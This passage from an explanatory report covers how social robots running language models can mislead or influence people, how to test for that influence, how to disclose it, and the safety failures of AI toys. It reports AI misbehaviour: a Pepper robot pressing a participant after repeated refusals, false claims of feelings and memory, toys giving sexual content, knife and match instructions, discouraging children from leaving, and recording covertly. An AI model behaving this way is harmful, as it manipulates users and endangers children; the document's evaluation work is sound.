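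| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |

The corrections worked about equally well, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself than when somebody else did (d of about 0.6 for both ratings). Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damaging a chatbot's credibility. However, participants rated Drew's credibility only at the end, so they may have trusted it more before they learned of the error.

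Some of this extra trust was unfounded. One participant thought the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong," but the experimenters had planned both the error and the correction, and Drew had learned nothing. A robot's apology can similarly suggest that a faulty sensor has been fixed when it will fail again. If nobody has fixed the cause, the robot should tell people: "I said the jug was in room 12, but I left it in room 14. My map is still wrong, so please check my next delivery."

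When correcting a statement, Drew also asked why the person believed it, gave evidence against it and invited the person to think again. That works in a conversation about spinach, but it takes too long when someone could be hurt. A robot that has just told someone it is safe to walk behind it, and then detects its own arm swinging round, has to stop the arm first and keep the correction to a word or two.

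A robot's mistakes can be harder to correct than a chatbot's, which can be corrected in the same window where they were made. If a robot makes a false statement to three people in a corridor, two of them may have gone home before it can correct itself. To reach them, the software has to keep a record of what the robot said and roughly who was there, which raises privacy problems. A message to the staff on duty might be a reasonable compromise.

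### Feelings, memories and identity

During its small talk, Drew told people that Italian was its favourite cuisine. Sen and Lee included such remarks because earlier research had found that people open up more to a chatbot that seems to share something about itself. The statement is false, since Drew doesn't eat, but it may not have deceived anyone, because the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot.

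Akbulut and colleagues define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. By that definition, a remark that nobody believes doesn't deceive. On this view, when Drew names a favourite cuisine, the remark is like a line in a puppet show. The audience knows a puppeteer is speaking and would find constant reminders tiresome.

However, people don't always keep in mind what they know. One participant wrote, "I forgot that Drew was AI." Mazzola and colleagues cite research in which people readily credited robots with thoughts, beliefs and emotions. Someone may correctly say that the robot is a machine and still expect it to care whether she falls. The puppet show also has a clear end, while a companion robot may talk to the same person every day for years.

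A robot's claim to have feelings can also influence people who don't believe it. A woman might be sure that her robot can't be lonely and still put off going to bed after it says "I'll miss you", much as one of Pineda and colleagues' participants felt bad about ending a conversation with an industrial arm. Whether a machine could have feelings is disputed, but "I'll miss you" isn't evidence either way, because a model trained on human text can produce the sentence whether or not it has feelings.

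Knowing that the robot is a machine protects people much less from false claims about memory. People know that a machine can't taste pasta, but they also know that it can store information, so they have good reason to believe a robot that says, "I remember how happy you were when Ana visited." The robot's record might contain only "daughter Ana, visit Sunday", and the model may have added the happiness because it usually goes with visits. A resident with a poor memory could come to rely on that account of the visit. The robot could keep to the record and say, "Ana came on Sunday. How was it?"

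Claims about identity can mislead in the same way, and a model can make them without any prompting from its designers. In Pineda and colleagues' experiment, the robot arm claimed during small talk to be another robot. Suppose a care home has six identical robots. When one of them says "I brought your lunch yesterday", a different one may have brought it, which matters if the resident wants to know which one left the tray on the stairs. She may also make the opposite mistake and tell one robot a secret without realising that all six share a memory. The robot should be able to tell her which machine it is and which of the others can use what she has said.

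There are reasons to keep some personal talk. One of the blind participants in Young and colleagues' study wanted the guide robot to introduce itself by name because that would make the two of them feel like a team. The robot can give a name without saying anything false. Sen and Lee found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself (a correlation of 0.38), and they recommend building rapport partly for that reason. But the same rapport may have made Drew's false statement about spinach more convincing, and people can come to distrust it. One person who got the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

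Robot speech can keep much of its warmth without the false claims. If the robot has the information, it can replace "I missed you" with "You were away for three days. Your crossword's still on the table."

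## Testing whether the robot changes what people believe or do

A robot can pass every check on what it says and still change what people believe or do in ways nobody intended. To find out whether it does, a team has to compare people who have heard the robot with people who haven't.

### Naming what might change

Nobody can test for influence in general, so a team testing a robot starts by choosing one belief, norm or behaviour. Suppose a visitor in a care home tells the robot, "Read me one of her letters," and the robot asks, "The one from the bank or the one from her son?" The question implies that the robot would read either letter, which could weaken the norm that people don't read a resident's post without her permission.

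A permissibility rating from 1 to 7 would show whether people judge reading someone else's letter less strictly after hearing the robot, but not whether they would act differently. Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and behaviour. After a conversation about a public policy, participants could sign a petition that matched their view and donate part of a bonus payment to an invented non-profit. In the letter experiment, a researcher could ask participants to sort papers that include an open letter, and note who reads it.

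The team should also test the robot on the topics it will discuss and with the kind of people it will meet, because a test of investment advice in London reveals little about health advice in Delhi. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in the UK and the US, and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. Their model was most influential on finance and least on health.

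### Choosing a comparison

| Comparison group | What a difference between the groups would show |
|---|---|
| People who think again without a robot | Whether the conversation changed anything |
| People who hear a harmless exchange with the same robot | Whether the troubling exchange caused the change |
| People who read the same words on a screen | What the voice and body add |
| People who hear a human say the same words | Whether a robot is more or less influential than a person |

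For the letters, the harmless exchange could begin with "Take her one of her letters," so that the robot's question can stay the same word for word. But the two groups would then hear different commands, and the command alone might change people's minds, as it might have in the Pepper videos. The team could control for this by adding a group whose recording stops after "Read me one of her letters," before the robot replies.

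A study can miss a robot's influence if its comparison group also receives persuasive material. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the comparison group read cards that favoured one side. On health, the cards worked so well that people who talked to one version of the model were less likely to strengthen their original belief than people who read the cards. The model may still have influenced the people who talked to it. To measure the total effect, a team needs a comparison group that receives no arguments.

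Comparing a robot with a human requires more participants, because the human advisers are participants too. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with human advisers, 401 people finished but only 263 provided data on being persuaded. Using human advisers also weakened the random assignment, because people who waited three minutes without finding a human partner got the language model instead. They made up 47% of the language model group. If people who sign up at quiet times are easier or harder to persuade, their reassignment could distort the comparison.

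### Written, filmed or live

Written exchanges are inexpensive and give all participants the same words, so a team can compare many wordings quickly. Video adds the robot's voice, gestures and timing while keeping the words the same. Only a live meeting shows what people do around the robot, and it lets a researcher ask them why, as Jackson and Williams recommend.

Live experiments take longer and break down more often. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) tested two robot personalities online with 66 people before 68 others played a game with a robot in the laboratory. The laboratory study lost five participants to technical faults. Other teams could likewise screen many wordings in writing, then run live experiments on the few that seem most worrying. Written results alone aren't enough to clear an utterance if its influence might depend on the robot being in the room.

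### Asking before and after

People start with different views, so it helps to measure how much each person's view changes. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the number of participants needed by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the team needs roughly half as many people.

The drawback is that the first question can prime people. A participant who has just rated whether staff may read a resident's post will have that in mind when the robot asks about letters. She may notice an implication she would otherwise have missed, or repeat her first answer to seem consistent.

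Jackson and Williams expected priming in their video study, so they had all participants begin by reading that it is important for robots to behave ethically, which made them alert to morality before both sets of ratings. The control group read the same text and answered the same questions, so priming alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But the effect might be larger or smaller in most bystanders, who haven't been thinking about robot ethics.

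A team can check whether asking a question beforehand affects the results by asking it to only half of each group, which is called a Solomon four-group design. If the robot has about the same effect in both halves, the first question probably didn't matter. Hiding the key question among others about food and furniture also helps reduce its influence.

The analysis should allow for changes in both directions. Jackson and Williams used two-tailed tests in the video study because a robot's question might conceivably have made people stricter.

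### Debriefing and following up

After the last rating, the researchers have to explain what they were testing and correct anything false that the robot said. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) were warned about contentious content and could stop at any time, but they learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The quiz is worth copying because people can click past a page of text without reading it.

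Debriefing makes it harder to find out whether an effect lasts. If the researchers correct a belief on the first day, a rating two weeks later can't measure how long the robot's influence would have lasted without the correction. Postponing the debriefing solves this but leaves people misinformed for two weeks. An ethics board might allow that for opinions about paintings, but for beliefs about medicine, the team should debrief at once and use the later rating to check that the correction lasted.

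The follow-up should also include new examples so that people can't answer from memory, as they could in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. A team that tested a norm about letters could ask about diaries and phone messages two weeks later.

### Twelve people and a Pepper robot

The 2025 pilot in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* shows how much a small live study can reveal and where it falls short. Twelve people, with an average age of 29, each spent about an hour on the study, which included three tasks with a Pepper robot that ran on a GPT-4 model:

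- dividing 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities
- dividing 20 school lessons among five subjects
- dividing 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient.

After each first answer, Pepper argued for whichever option had received the least. It was prompted to persist without compromising. Participants could question it and then answer again, and they followed its suggestion in 22 of 36 attempts (61%).

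Questionnaires before and after the session showed no sign that participants' general attitudes to the topics had changed. One participant said the robot wasn't persuasive at all because it was "too robot-like", yet she had followed all three of its suggestions. A team that had only asked users whether the robot influenced them would have recorded her as unaffected.

The researchers also varied Pepper's clothes and what its prompt said about them, with four people in each group.

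| Pepper's appearance and prompt | Suggestions followed | Average increase in the least-favoured option | Follow-up questions from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clothes | 6 of 12 | 46% | 7 |
| Jacket and glasses | 7 of 12 | 22% | 6 |
| Jacket and glasses, which the prompt presented as signs of competence | 9 of 12 | 37% | 19 |

People followed the most suggestions from the robot with the extra prompt, but the unclothed robot produced the largest change, perhaps because of two unusual participants. With so few people, either ranking could be due to chance. A team that hadn't chosen its main measure in advance could also pick whichever result it preferred.

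The pilot's biggest gap is that nobody did the tasks without Pepper's arguments. People often change an answer when someone asks them again. Somebody who has given a charity only 5 francs can't go much lower, so if she changes her answer at random, the charity will probably get more. Since Pepper always argued for the smallest option, some of these changes would have looked like compliance.

The fixed order of the tasks also makes their results hard to compare. Participants followed 6 of 12 suggestions about charities, 7 about lessons and 9 about food. Pepper's advice about food may have been the most convincing, or participants may have followed it more often because the food task always came last, when they had got used to the robot and said they trusted it more. The researchers didn't shuffle the tasks because the language model couldn't reliably follow a more complicated procedure.

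### When nobody tells the robot what to argue for

The pilot tested deliberate persuasion. To test for unintended influence instead, a team would delete the instruction to argue and give the robot the prompt it will have in everyday use. Participants would divide the lessons, talk with the robot about the timetable, and then divide them again. A comparison group would spend the same time thinking alone.

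Without a target option, the team can't count compliance, but it could ask someone who hasn't seen the final answers to read each transcript and judge which subject the robot favoured, then check whether participants moved towards that subject. It could also compare the group averages. If the average number of mathematics lessons rises from five to six among people who talked to the robot and stays at five in the other group, the model probably has a leaning towards mathematics that nobody gave it.

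Many unintended effects would be too rare for this design to detect. Suppose the robot asks a troubling question in one conversation out of ten, and hearing it shifts people's ratings by one standard deviation. The average difference between people who talked to the robot and people who didn't would then be only 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 1,600 people per group.

Estimating the effect in two parts is much cheaper. Automated tests can estimate how often the robot makes the troubling statement, and an experiment in which everyone in one group hears it can estimate how much it changes what people believe or do. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough average effect.

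### How many people to test

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For two equal groups and the usual significance level of 5%, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table also gives the margin of error, which is half the width of the estimated effect's 95% confidence interval.

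| True effect (d) | People per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 15 | ± 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 64 | ± 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 400 | ± 0.14 |

Jackson and Williams's video study estimated an effect of 1.03 on participants' own view. A team repeating the study should recruit more than the 15 people per group which that estimate implies, because the plausible range for the effect went down to 0.49, which would require 67. *Robots with Attitudes* used simulations to choose a target of 32 people per group and ended up with 30 and 33. By the formula, groups of that size can reliably detect effects of about 0.7 or more.

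Percentages should also be reported with margins of error. If the pilot's 36 attempts had been independent, the 95% interval around 61% would run from about 45% to 75%. But each person contributed three attempts, and someone who gives in once may be more likely to give in again. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is how strongly one person's attempts resemble each other. If ρ is 0.5, the 36 attempts count as only 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 39% to 80%. If each person always did the same thing, ρ would be 1 and the interval would run from about 34% to 83%.

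Extra conversations with the same few people therefore add less information than they seem to. A team with money for 100 conversations usually learns more from 100 people who each talk to the robot once than from 20 people who each talk to it five times.

### When the robot never says the same thing twice

In a video study, everyone in a group hears the same sentence, but a robot that uses a language model has a different conversation with each participant. In the pilot, Pepper was prompted to persist. It kept pressing one participant after she had clearly refused twice, but it didn't persist with two others, even when they asked for its opinion. Averaging over these conversations mixes quite different treatments.

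The team should log every utterance and gesture with its time, along with the prompt and the exact model version. It should also record audio, with participants' consent, so that it can tell which question the robot was answering when the speech recogniser mishears. Pepper's recogniser misheard at least one word in 92 of 234 spoken inputs, and in 68 of those cases the reply made sense anyway, so the participant never noticed.

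Vonschallen and colleagues recommend measuring how consistent a robot's behaviour is, within and between groups, by comparing message length, the number and type of gestures, and how many words the messages share. They also suggest reading transcripts to check that changing the prompt changed what the agent said. If it didn't, the groups received the same treatment, and comparing them can't measure the prompt's effect.

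In transcript coding, two people who don't know which group a transcript belongs to mark each robot turn for features chosen in advance, such as flattery, a recommendation, a factual claim, pressure after a refusal, or an implied willingness to do something forbidden. They can add categories for unexpected features. The pilot's two coders settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate how often they had agreed. That is reasonable for exploring 12 people's conversations, but a team that wants to compare this year's robot with next year's needs to know how reliable its coding is.

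The usual measure of agreement between coders is Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each mark 10% of turns as flattery, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of turns by chance alone. If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44.

Results apply only to the version tested. Before an update, the team can give the new model a saved set of users' remarks and code its replies. If the new model flatters people twice as often, or starts asking "which one?" about letters, the team should repeat the relevant experiment with people. Saved remarks can't reproduce a whole conversation, because users would have responded differently to the new replies, so the team still needs some live conversations.

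### What automated tests can replace

Automated tests are good at counting what a robot says and does. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) present software for running such tests on physical robots. They set up a small safety test in under two days, and each further model took three to eight hours, so a team could easily repeat a test of this kind after every update. They ran each task 20 times per model, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. A fault that never appears in 20 trials could still have a long-run rate of up to about 14%, since 20 trials would miss a fault that common roughly 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

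Counting manipulative phrases in a robot's speech doesn't measure their effect on listeners. When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use manipulative tactics, the share of its replies on public policy that contained one rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but people's beliefs and behaviour often changed no more than they did without that instruction. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A robot that uses few suspicious phrases may therefore influence people more than one that uses many.

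Language models can do some of the coding if people first check their work. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) graded how well models handle 1,632 tasks in which a robot must choose, for instance, between proceeding, refusing and asking for clarification. GPT-5 agreed with human experts on 93.7% of a sample of responses to single images (kappa = 0.87). Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the tasks, with fully correct responses to 56.1% of the single-image ones.

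*EmbodiSafety*'s figure for harmful acceptance covers only cases in which a model proceeds with a task it should refuse. It could therefore miss the "which one?" fault, as a count of abstentions could in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*. Opus 5.5 scored 0%, but that doesn't show how often it asks questions about such tasks.

None of the robot benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 covered here measures a change in what people believe or do. Leet and colleagues score task success and refusals. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which tests reasoning about physical safety. *LUDIUS* (2026) comes closer because it tests social behaviour in everyday situations, but the residents' reactions are written in advance or generated by software. *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots* (2026) is a proposal, and its evaluations have not begun.

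*How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks are mostly neither interactive nor embodied. Experiments with people have a similar gap. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies, and the measures it describes mainly concern how well the robot performed and what people thought of it, including its speed, accuracy, likeability and apparent intelligence. It has no separate category for changes in users' beliefs or moral judgements.

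*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed measures of flattery and found that none assessed how people perceive it. Rehani and colleagues' questionnaire has since provided such a measure.

### Simulated users

Having a second language model play the participant is quicker than recruiting people, but it can give inaccurate results. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated users with people in an earlier experiment, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on confident answers about college mathematics 90% of the time and on hesitant ones 15% of the time. The best simulated user in the main comparison differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

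It also did badly at predicting how reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics. Its average error was 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu used fairly small open models, so larger recent ones might do better, but a team would have to show that with human data on its own question.

Other comparisons find similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found the simulated ones too cooperative, too alike and too positive. Real users get frustrated and express themselves ambiguously, and a robot that is never given an ambiguous order has no reason to ask "which one?". *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular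 English and Indian English. A team that relied on simulated users would know least about these speakers, whose speech its recogniser may also handle badly.

Simulations can also mislead a team about sample sizes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two sets of comparisons in which language models' estimates correlated with human results (at roughly 0.85 and 0.5) but overstated the size of the effects. If the simulated effect size is 0.5 and the real one is 0.25, the team will recruit 64 people per group when it needs 256, and will probably miss the effect.

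Simulated users are still useful before the real study. The pilot's researchers tested their prompts on simulated conversations before trying them on Pepper, which is an easy way to find out whether the robot stops following the task halfway through. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants' reasoning to check whether different groups understand a questionnaire's wording the same way. If some simulated participants take "Is it acceptable to read her letters?" to mean reading aloud to a resident with poor eyesight, the team can rewrite the question before paying anyone to answer it.

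### Reading a null result

When an experiment finds no significant difference, the team should first check the logs to see whether participants heard the troubling utterance. If only three of 64 participants heard it, the experiment hardly tested its effect.

The team should then look at the confidence interval. An estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 64 people per group has an interval from about −0.30 to 0.40, so a moderate effect remains possible. The same estimate with 400 people per group has an interval from −0.09 to 0.19, which rules out anything larger than a small effect. The pilot's finding on general attitudes is much weaker evidence than either, because a before-and-after comparison of 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations.

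A measure can also be too insensitive to pick up the robot's influence. To check, the team can add a group that hears the robot say outright that reading residents' letters is fine. If even that group's ratings don't change, the scale probably can't detect a subtler influence either.

Finally, an average change of zero can hide changes in opposite directions. If the robot makes some people more careless about privacy and offends others, who become stricter, the average stays the same while the ratings spread out. The team should compare the spread of the two groups as well as their averages.

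### What should block release

Some faults should block release without any experiment, for example if the robot implies that it would hurt someone or tells a resident to take a second dose.

For subtler influence, the team should decide beforehand how large an effect it would tolerate on each topic, because even small effects can matter. Suppose that 10% of staff would read a resident's letter if they found it open. If the tendency to do so follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations toward doing so would raise that to 14%. A home might accept a shift of that size in people's taste in music but not in their respect for privacy.

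The team then compares its limit with the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. If the limit is 0.2, the estimate of 0.05 passes with 400 people per group but fails with 64, because the smaller study's interval extends to about 0.4. Under this rule, the team bears the burden of uncertainty instead of the residents. A team that can't run a study with 800 participants can make the robot's speech safer, for example by using a fixed refusal for any order about letters.

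| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The interval extends beyond the limit | Don't release that function until the team has changed it or tested more people |
| The effect remains at follow-up despite the debriefing | Don't release it, even if the average effect is within the limit |
| The tests included only students, but the users are residents with dementia | Don't release it to residents on the strength of those tests |
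| The model or prompt has changed since the tests | Repeat the automated tests, and the human ones if the robot's speech has changed |
| The robot makes people stricter about a norm | Apply the same limit, and ask the people affected whether they want this influence |

The team should write down its limits on the robot's influence before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent a year building a robot will find reasons to accept a result that exceeds those limits.

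## Releasing the robot: disclosure, reporting and legal rules

After a robot passes its tests, it goes to people who know nothing about those tests. A care-home manager has to decide whether to buy it, a night nurse has to work beside it, and a resident's daughter may not know it exists until it speaks to her in the corridor.

Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, say that users should know, at a minimum, that a language model produces some of the robot's behaviour and that what it says may be wrong. Users should also see examples of typical failures and learn what data the robot keeps, who can see them and how to opt out. Matuszek and colleagues suggest putting this information in a guide that people go through during setup, and having the robot mention some of it in conversation.

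Whoever unpacks the robot sees the setup guide, and in a care home that person is probably a technician. Patients will ask the nurses their questions, so the nurses need good answers. The guidelines leave out bystanders, which is a serious gap because the Pepper videos suggested that an onlooker may be as susceptible to unintended influence as the person giving the order.

| Who | When | What they need to know | Who tells them |
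|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Before buying | Test results, known failures, which data leave the building | The supplier, in writing |
| Staff | Before their first shift with the robot | What it gets wrong, how to stop it, how to report a fault | A trainer, with a demonstration |
| Resident | At the first meeting, and again later | It's a machine, it can be wrong, it remembers conversations, she can send it away | A nurse she knows, then the robot |
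| Visitor | On arrival | A robot may speak to them and record them | A sign at the door |
| Anyone about to act on a risky answer | At that moment | What the robot hasn't checked | The robot |

The last row probably matters most, because a resident who hears a general warning in March won't be thinking of it in June when she asks whether she has taken her tablet.

Disclosure doesn't fix a fault such as a robot offering to hit people, and it can also become an excuse. Matuszek and colleagues warn of "transparency-washing", in which a supplier publishes long documents mainly to escape blame.

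### Does telling people work?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how short messages about language models change what people believe about them. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted under five minutes and were largely identical, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

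| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Average of the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video had mentioned five of the capacities. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left those five out, so people had extended the idea to capacities the video hadn't mentioned. The difference also appeared in a second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants.

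A company that prints "your new companion" on the box may therefore lead buyers to attribute more mental capacities to the robot before it speaks. But people who watched a video presenting language models as machines attributed about as many mental capacities to them as people who watched no video, perhaps because most adults already think of them as machines.

The second experiment also measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference overall. The machine video reduced agreement with Theta only when its answers contradicted themselves, to 57% compared with 62% across all groups.

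A reminder that the robot is a machine may help people act on a flaw they can see, but it doesn't help them spot a wrong answer that is internally consistent. Theta's answers also stayed on the screen, whereas someone listening to a robot would have to remember the start of a sentence to notice that the end contradicts it.

People might learn more from experience than from a notice. Among those who watched the companion video, participants who had worked with Theta rated its cognitive capacities lower (5.41) than participants who had not (5.83). The evidence is weak (p = 0.042), but the difference fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they got feedback. Staff training could therefore include a few questions that the robot is known to get wrong.

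Van Straten and colleagues tested disclosure with a Nao robot in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020). Children who learned that the robot lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness saw it as less humanlike and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it as other children did. Disclosure may therefore correct a child's beliefs about a robot without reducing the child's attachment to it or any influence that comes from that attachment.

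### What to report, and to whom

Researchers need more detail than users do. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams and colleagues list four considerations for anyone publishing work on a robot that uses a language model:

- **Model specification:** which model and version the researchers used, with what prompts, and whether they trained it further.
- **Motivation:** which capability the model replaces, why a simpler method wouldn't do, and how the model changes the robot's behaviour.
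- **Ethical risks and mitigation:** which known risks apply to this particular use, what the researchers did about them, and whether they told their ethics board.
- **Path to deployment:** whether the model is a stand-in or a permanent part. For a stand-in, researchers should explain what would replace it. For a permanent part, they should explain how others would need to validate it.

Matuszek and colleagues developed these into six questions after a 2024 workshop with more than 30 attendees. The new questions cover the model's role in the architecture and whether the researchers evaluated it separately or only as part of the whole robot. Matuszek and colleagues also ask for the dates of all queries, because a company can change a model that it hosts. Outside robotics, *Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo, 2026) offers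 eight guidelines drawn from a study with 18 authors and reviewers.

The workshop identified five groups who need information. Several of them would use a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data and limits.

| Group | What they need | Where they should find it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, including ethics boards | Architecture, model, data, exact prompts and risks, so that they can repeat and judge the work | Papers and ethics applications |
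| Engineers | Inputs, outputs, dependencies and known failures | Technical reports and model cards |
| End users | How the model affects the robot, and the risks to themselves and people they know | Guides, tutorials and the robot itself |
| Decision makers, such as parents and hospital managers | The same, plus data leaks and long-term costs, before they buy | Public specification sheets, model cards, training courses |
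| Lawyers and regulators | Where training data came from, how the robot uses people's data, how likely failures are and what they lead to | Policy briefs and public documents |

This list is the considered opinion of people in the field. Nobody has tested whether a manager who reads such a report chooses a better robot. None of the six questions is directly about whether the robot changes what people believe or do, so a team has to add that question itself.

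### A sample report

Suppose a company makes Pip, a care-home robot that delivers water and post and chats with residents. Pip, its model and all the figures below are invented.

| Question | Pip's report |
|---|---|
| Which model? | Larch 2.1, which its developer hosts. No further training. All tests took place from 5 to 30 October 2026. The appendix contains every prompt. |
| Why a language model, and why this one? | Residents asked for conversation, which templates can't provide. Of three models tried, Larch made the fewest claims that Pip's log didn't support. |
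| What does it do? | It chats and words delivery reports. Other software moves Pip, refuses forbidden orders and answers questions about medicine from templates. |
| How did the team evaluate it? | Model alone: replies to 2,000 saved remarks. Whole robot: an experiment with 800 adults. |
| Stand-in or permanent? | Permanent for chat. A stand-in for delivery reports, until templates cover them. |
| What are the risks? | Conversations go to the model's developer, which deletes them after 30 days. Pip fails to recognise 2% of remarks about medicine, so Larch sometimes answers them. Energy use is unknown. |
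| Does it influence people? | Hearing Pip shifted ratings of whether staff may read residents' letters by 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.09 to 0.19). The limit, set beforehand, was 0.2. No resident with dementia took part, so Pip isn't for use with them. |

The admissions are the most useful part of the report for a buyer. A manager who reads that Pip sometimes uses the wrong software to answer questions about medicine can tell the nurses to listen for it. If she read only that Pip "uses advanced safety filters", she would have nothing to act on.

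### Talking toys

Toys are a hard case for release because children aged 7 to 9 have gone along with robots that were plainly wrong, and few children that age will read a model card. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) explains that older talking toys, such as Mattel's Hello Barbie, used constrained, task-specific AI. Newer ones run on language models like those in chatbots for adults.

The U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested several talking toys in 2025. According to its report, quoted by FlowingData (2025), the toys' safeguards varied and sometimes failed entirely. One toy discussed sex at length and raised topics that the testers hadn't. Two toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go, much like the imagined companion robot that sounds hurt at bedtime. The children's advocacy group Fairplay similarly warned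 that such toys can create "false trust and friendship" (Michigan Public, 2025).

The companies responded differently. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after PIRG found that its Kumma teddy bear talked about sex and told users where to find knives. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to the model the bear used. Alilo, which makes a talking bunny, announced a "rigorous and detailed review".

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. The table shows the results described in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

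| Toy | What PIRG found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, instructions for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers for the second year running; where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
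| Ropet Kamomo | Did the same, and took unexpected photos even in a mode that its maker says prevents them |

Some of these answers also imply things they don't state. After listing where a family might keep plastic bags, the bunny added, "Let's try checking those spots." A child could conclude that looking for the bags is a game they are playing together. The panda said that it's important to light a match safely, but advice on how to do something safely implies that the listener may do it. A filter that looks only for dangerous words might accept that sentence because it includes a warning.

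The panda's and the bunny's filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Long conversations are risky even if a filter stays equally reliable. If one in every 100 replies is bad and gets through, the chance of at least one bad reply in 60 is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A maker that tests only single questions will badly underestimate what a child might hear in an afternoon.

PIRG's testers were researchers, so the results show what the toys can say, but not how often children hear it or what they do afterwards. Other testers have found similar faults. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children.

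Responsibility for these toys is split between AI companies and toy makers. PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, complains that AI companies say their chatbots aren't for children but leave it to unvetted toy makers to make them safe. According to the coalition of child-safety groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay, one plush bunny sold for three-year-olds could connect to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's terms exclude anyone under 13. Kumma improved, so a maker can fix a toy, but Alilo's bunny shows that an announced review doesn't guarantee a fix. A parent in a shop can't tell whether a toy has been fixed.

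In that letter, sent on 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked the two companies to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they're safe. Both companies replied with general statements about safety and legal compliance, and neither promised to stop. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two of the tested toys. In Britain, 52 members of Parliament made a similar demand to the government, according to Mortimer's *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (2026). The article's headline describes a toy that repeated a request for a child to jump off a balcony.

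### California's pause

California went further with Senate Bill 867, which bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026). *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes it as covering toys for children under 16.

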